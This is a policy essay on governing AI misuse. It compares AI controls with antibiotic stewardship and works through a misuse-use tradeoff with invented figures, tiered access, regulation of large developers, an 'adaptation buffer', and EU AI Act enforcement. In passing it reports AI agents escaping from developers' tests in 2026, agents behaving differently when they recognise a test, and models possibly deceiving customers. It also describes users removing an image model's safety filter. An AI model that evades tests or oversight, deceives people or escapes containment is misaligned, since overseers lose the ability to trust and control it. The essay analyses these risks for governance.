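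Defenders of the comparison can answer that hospitals have long controlled bacteria, which do not follow instructions either. Developers can isolate agents much as hospitals isolate infected patients, and the misconfigured tests show that some developers had not yet done this basic job well. On this view, the incidents support stewardship, as long as its rules bind developers as well as customers.

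Chassang would add a form of control with no equivalent in medicine, in which well-behaved agents refuse to deal with badly behaved ones. He acknowledges that it works only while production is spread among many agents. If a few integrated systems did nearly everything, no agent would be able to refuse. Agents would also need a way to learn how their partners behave, and he suspects that companies could not fully prove this to outsiders without revealing trade secrets.

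The comparison is weakest on testing. A trial of penicillin is a fair guide to how the drug will work in the next patient because it acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Engineers cannot assume this about an AI agent that can recognise a test, since it may behave differently during one. They can make tests harder to recognise and compare the results with records of ordinary use, but a good result is still weaker evidence about an agent than about a drug.

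## Rules on use, on access and on development

A pharmacist who watches a patient swallow methadone is enforcing a rule on use. Governments can also write rules on access, which limit who may have a technology, and rules on development, which limit what anyone may build. The best choice depends on where the harm comes from. If most of it comes from how the technology is deployed, as it did when farmers fed antibiotics to healthy chickens, a rule on use removes most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit. If one person could cause a catastrophe in a single attempt, punishing that person afterwards does little good, so a government has to consider limiting access or development.

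AI needs both kinds of rule. A hospital can deal with doctors' loss of skill by deciding when they use AI software. Relying on similar guidance would be unwise for a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

### The case for regulating uses

A regulator usually knows more about a technology's effects once people are using it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into three stages, which it calls the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the ability to do harm, uses it, and may then face consequences. To limit fake sexual images of real people, for example, a developer can remove sexual pictures from an image model's training data, a social network can take the fakes down, and the police can prosecute whoever made them.

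The developer acts first but knows least about what the user intends. A crude filter that blocks any request containing the word "breast" might block one for a picture of a swimmer doing the breaststroke. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter account of the same argument by Anderljung and Hazell, therefore recommends acting at the later stages where possible and restricting capabilities only when that is not enough.

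In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) objected that the draft put too much responsibility on developers. It favoured the "least-cost avoider" principle, which assigns legal responsibility for a harm to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost.

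Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write false invoices, which cost companies £10 million a year. The companies could prevent nearly all of this loss for £1 million by phoning suppliers before paying. The developer could prevent it only by making the chatbot refuse to write any invoices, which would cost honest customers £50 million. The companies are the least-cost avoiders, so they should make the calls.

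ICLE also argued that almost any tool, including encryption, is dual-use, so a regulator learns very little from the label. It wanted rules to address demonstrable harms or, failing that, marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to measure. It warned that some of the proposed safeguards would be impossible for open-source projects, which cannot both publish a model's weights and protect them from theft.

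These are good arguments about false invoices, but the least-cost avoider may be different when the harm is severe. If a developer could spend £5 million a year to stop its AI from helping people make a virus, that would be much cheaper than preparing every hospital and household for an epidemic. Waiting for demonstrable harm is also reasonable only when people can survive that harm.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, including Anderljung, agreed that NIST's definition was unclear. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, estimated that at least 180 published models already met its technical criteria, though they thought few, if any, posed serious risks. They recommended listing which models the definition covers, such as those above set thresholds of dangerous capability, and which it does not. Less capable models would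 face lighter requirements. This would make the label useful, provided someone can measure those capabilities.

Rules on use can also be more burdensome than they sound. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a Texas bill that would have required companies to assess any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or other services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Customers would also have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might find difficult. If a model had learned to deceive people, its customers probably couldn't tell, and it might be deceiving some of them too.

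### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Restricting a capability nearly always prevents some legitimate use as well as misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each of them:

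Value Ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) / (number of uses × average value)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught × average effect on them) / (share of uses caught × average effect on them)

A restriction is worth imposing if the harm it prevents is greater than the legitimate value lost, leaving aside the cost of running it.

The numbers in this example are all invented. People ask a model 10 million legitimate biology questions a year, each worth £2 to the person asking. A filter blocks 90 per cent of attempts at misuse, but also 1 per cent of the legitimate questions, which loses £200,000 of value a year. The mild misuse is cheating on homework, which does £50 of harm each time. The severe misuse is an attempt to make a biological weapon, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs £100 billion, so the expected harm of each attempt is £1 million.

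| | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total expected harm | £50,000 | £10 million |
| Harm the filter prevents | £45,000 | £9 million |
| Legitimate value lost | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Misuse-Use Tradeoff | 0.225 | 45 |

The filter costs more than it saves if cheating is the only misuse, but it is easily worthwhile against weapons, and even a much less accurate one could be. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI program for detecting AI-written text that caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text. A biology filter with the same accuracy would prevent £2.6 million of expected harm and lose £1.8 million of legitimate value.

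Refusing all biology questions would prevent all £10 million of the severe harm but lose all £20 million of legitimate value. This ban's tradeoff would be 0.5, so it would do more harm than good. With 100 attempts a year, its tradeoff would rise to 5, but the filter would still be better, with a net gain of £89.8 million compared with £80 million for the ban. A tradeoff above 1 shows only that a restriction is better than doing nothing, so regulators also need to compare it with narrower restrictions.

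This calculation depends on the chance of a disaster, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the filter's tradeoff would be 0.45 and the restriction would not be worthwhile. The filter breaks even at about 1 in 4.5 million, so a regulator only has to judge whether the true chance is higher than that. Experiments such as the laboratory trial with novices can help, though they measure only some of the steps an attacker would have to complete.

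Besides using the equation, Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capability are most justified when the harm is large, when later measures would not be enough, and when the restriction has little effect on legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the second condition because defending a city against one is so hard. Some programs have so little legitimate use that almost any restriction would be worthwhile. Their example is DeepNude, an app that removed women's clothes from photographs.

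Attackers will also try to get round a restriction, which lowers the share of misuse it catches. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping some details of detection secret, since drivers who know where the speed cameras are can slow down only there. Someone blocked by a restriction might train their own model, but the restriction would still reduce the number of people able to cause harm.

### Reserve antibiotics and restricted AI models

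Tiered access applies different restrictions to different users, so a developer can sell a model widely without giving every customer its most dangerous abilities. In 2026 Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, under the names Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber features.

WHO's Reserve antibiotics, its drugs of last resort, are a reasonable comparison for AI models with restricted access. In both cases, most people get something adequate for ordinary purposes, and a gatekeeper controls the strongest tools. A patient with an uncomplicated bladder infection rarely needs a Reserve drug, just as someone writing a shopping website rarely needs a model that can break into a bank. Denying them access does little harm, so the restriction is well targeted.

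Hospitals restrict a drug to preserve it for later patients, whereas OpenAI restricts a tool to keep it away from attackers. A developer therefore has to be stricter about who gets access than a hospital has to be about any single prescription.

Doctors and AI developers also judge different things when they decide who gets access. A doctor examines and tests the patient to find out which drug will work, and the patient's honesty usually has little to do with whether he needs a Reserve antibiotic. A developer has to decide whether a customer is trustworthy. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers against lists of known scammers and possible terrorists, and watching for accounts that repeatedly produce suspicious material. These checks do little to stop someone with a clean record who behaves normally until the attack.

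Those with the greater need for access may also find it harder to show that they can be trusted. A small charity with an old server may need help finding software flaws more than Amazon does, but Amazon can prove its identity and purpose more easily. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it admits and may lose those it refuses to a competitor. In many countries doctors earn nothing extra by prescribing a Reserve antibiotic, but where they sell drugs themselves they have a similar conflict. An independent body could decide who qualifies for access, or at least hear appeals from people the developer turns away.

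Finally, tiered access works only while the developer controls the weights, which are far easier to copy than tablets. Users who have the weights may be able to remove the restrictions that separate the lower tier from the higher one. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model with published weights, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

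### Regulating large developers

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, want most rules for frontier AI to apply to companies instead of to models or uses. They object to laws whose coverage depends on a property of a model, usually the computing power used to train it. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

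OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, showed the problem with this approach. It gave better answers when it had more time to work on them, so its abilities depended partly on computing power used after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at programming than many larger models but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's limit. The computing power used in training can also be hard to measure, because officials would have to decide, for example, whether to count a failed training run or the computing power one model uses to generate data for another.

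A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous capability. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities, and governments currently depend on developers for much of what they know about these risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators judge a medicine mainly as a product, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's failures can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI companies are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models and the software around them. The rules for such developers could range from reporting new risks to inspections as intensive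 as those at nuclear power stations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these.

The escapes during developers' own tests in 2026 support the proposal for a law that covers the company, because rules for customers would not have applied to those tests. Such a law can also deal with risks that do not come from a model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or a spy who steals a new training method.

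Companies might try to avoid the law by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance in banking. So few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to hide one would be fairly obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that smaller developers may also produce dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to develop and the cost halves every six months. After two years another company could reproduce it for $62.5 million, far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but reply that the largest developers would still pose risks of their own, so supervising them would be necessary even if it were not enough. That seems right, but the faster capabilities spread, the smaller the share of the danger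 such a law would cover.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a way to deal with this spread. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic but doubts that anyone can keep a capability scarce indefinitely.

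Toner distinguishes two targets for policy. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced systems can do at the time. Governments can track it fairly easily because only a few companies can afford to train such systems. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. It becomes harder to control every year because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Toner writes that a task that first needs one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

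To illustrate this, she imagines that building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few mines and factories. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI could likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner therefore wants governments to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is known to be coming and when it becomes widely available. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop drugs that work against many viruses, and help power companies improve their security. Toner stresses that she is not an expert in these fields and offers the measures only as examples.

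Forecasting new abilities and delaying the release of model weights can both lengthen the buffer. Suppose researchers can foresee an ability six months before a frontier model has it, and other developers take a year to catch up. Governments then have 18 months to prepare. If leading developers also delay publishing weights for six months, the buffer grows to two years. Toner supports such delays, so her disagreement with advocates of tighter control is mainly about how long the control can last. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview for a similar purpose. Refuges also gave cotton growers more time before pests became resistant.

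The buffer may be too short. By one estimate, open models lag closed ones by three months on average, which is long enough to repair many software flaws but not to develop and test a new vaccine. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes published models more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. Toner concedes that her approach could fail if AI advances very quickly, but argues that using the available time well is still more promising than trying to restrict access for ever.

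Toner's reply is more convincing for cyberattacks than for pandemics. Governments should therefore start on slow defences such as vaccines before a model reaches the dangerous level, and restrict access in the meantime. She does not apply her argument to the danger that AI systems themselves might take control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

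### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. Some duties depend on what a system is for, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed these "high-risk" duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. One reason was that the technical standards were late.

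Duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. These duties apply however customers use the model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and order changes. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the EU can cut companies off from its market.

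Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a model is presumed to be in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to such limits applies here too, although the Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code but Meta did not.

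On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban that falls between a rule on use and a rule on capability. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company breaks the law if it sells a system for that purpose, or if users could foreseeably produce the images without much technical work and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ability to make such images is not enough on its own to make a system illegal. The ban therefore covers an application like DeepNude but not a general image model with good filters. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

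The AI Office first used its new powers over general-purpose models in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of its requests for information concerned safety, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

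On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a full picture. She told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said formal investigations were possible.

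Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that it was unclear how far the Act applies to these incidents, and it remains so. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubted that the Act covered the escapes, while a Commission official argued that it could if an escaped model affected the EU market. If the experts are right, the EU's rules on models have a gap at the stage where several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 took place. A law covering all of developers' activities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, could close that gap.

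The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to do its own checks of developers' claims about computing power and test results. In the summer the AI Office added 38 people to monitor companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek.
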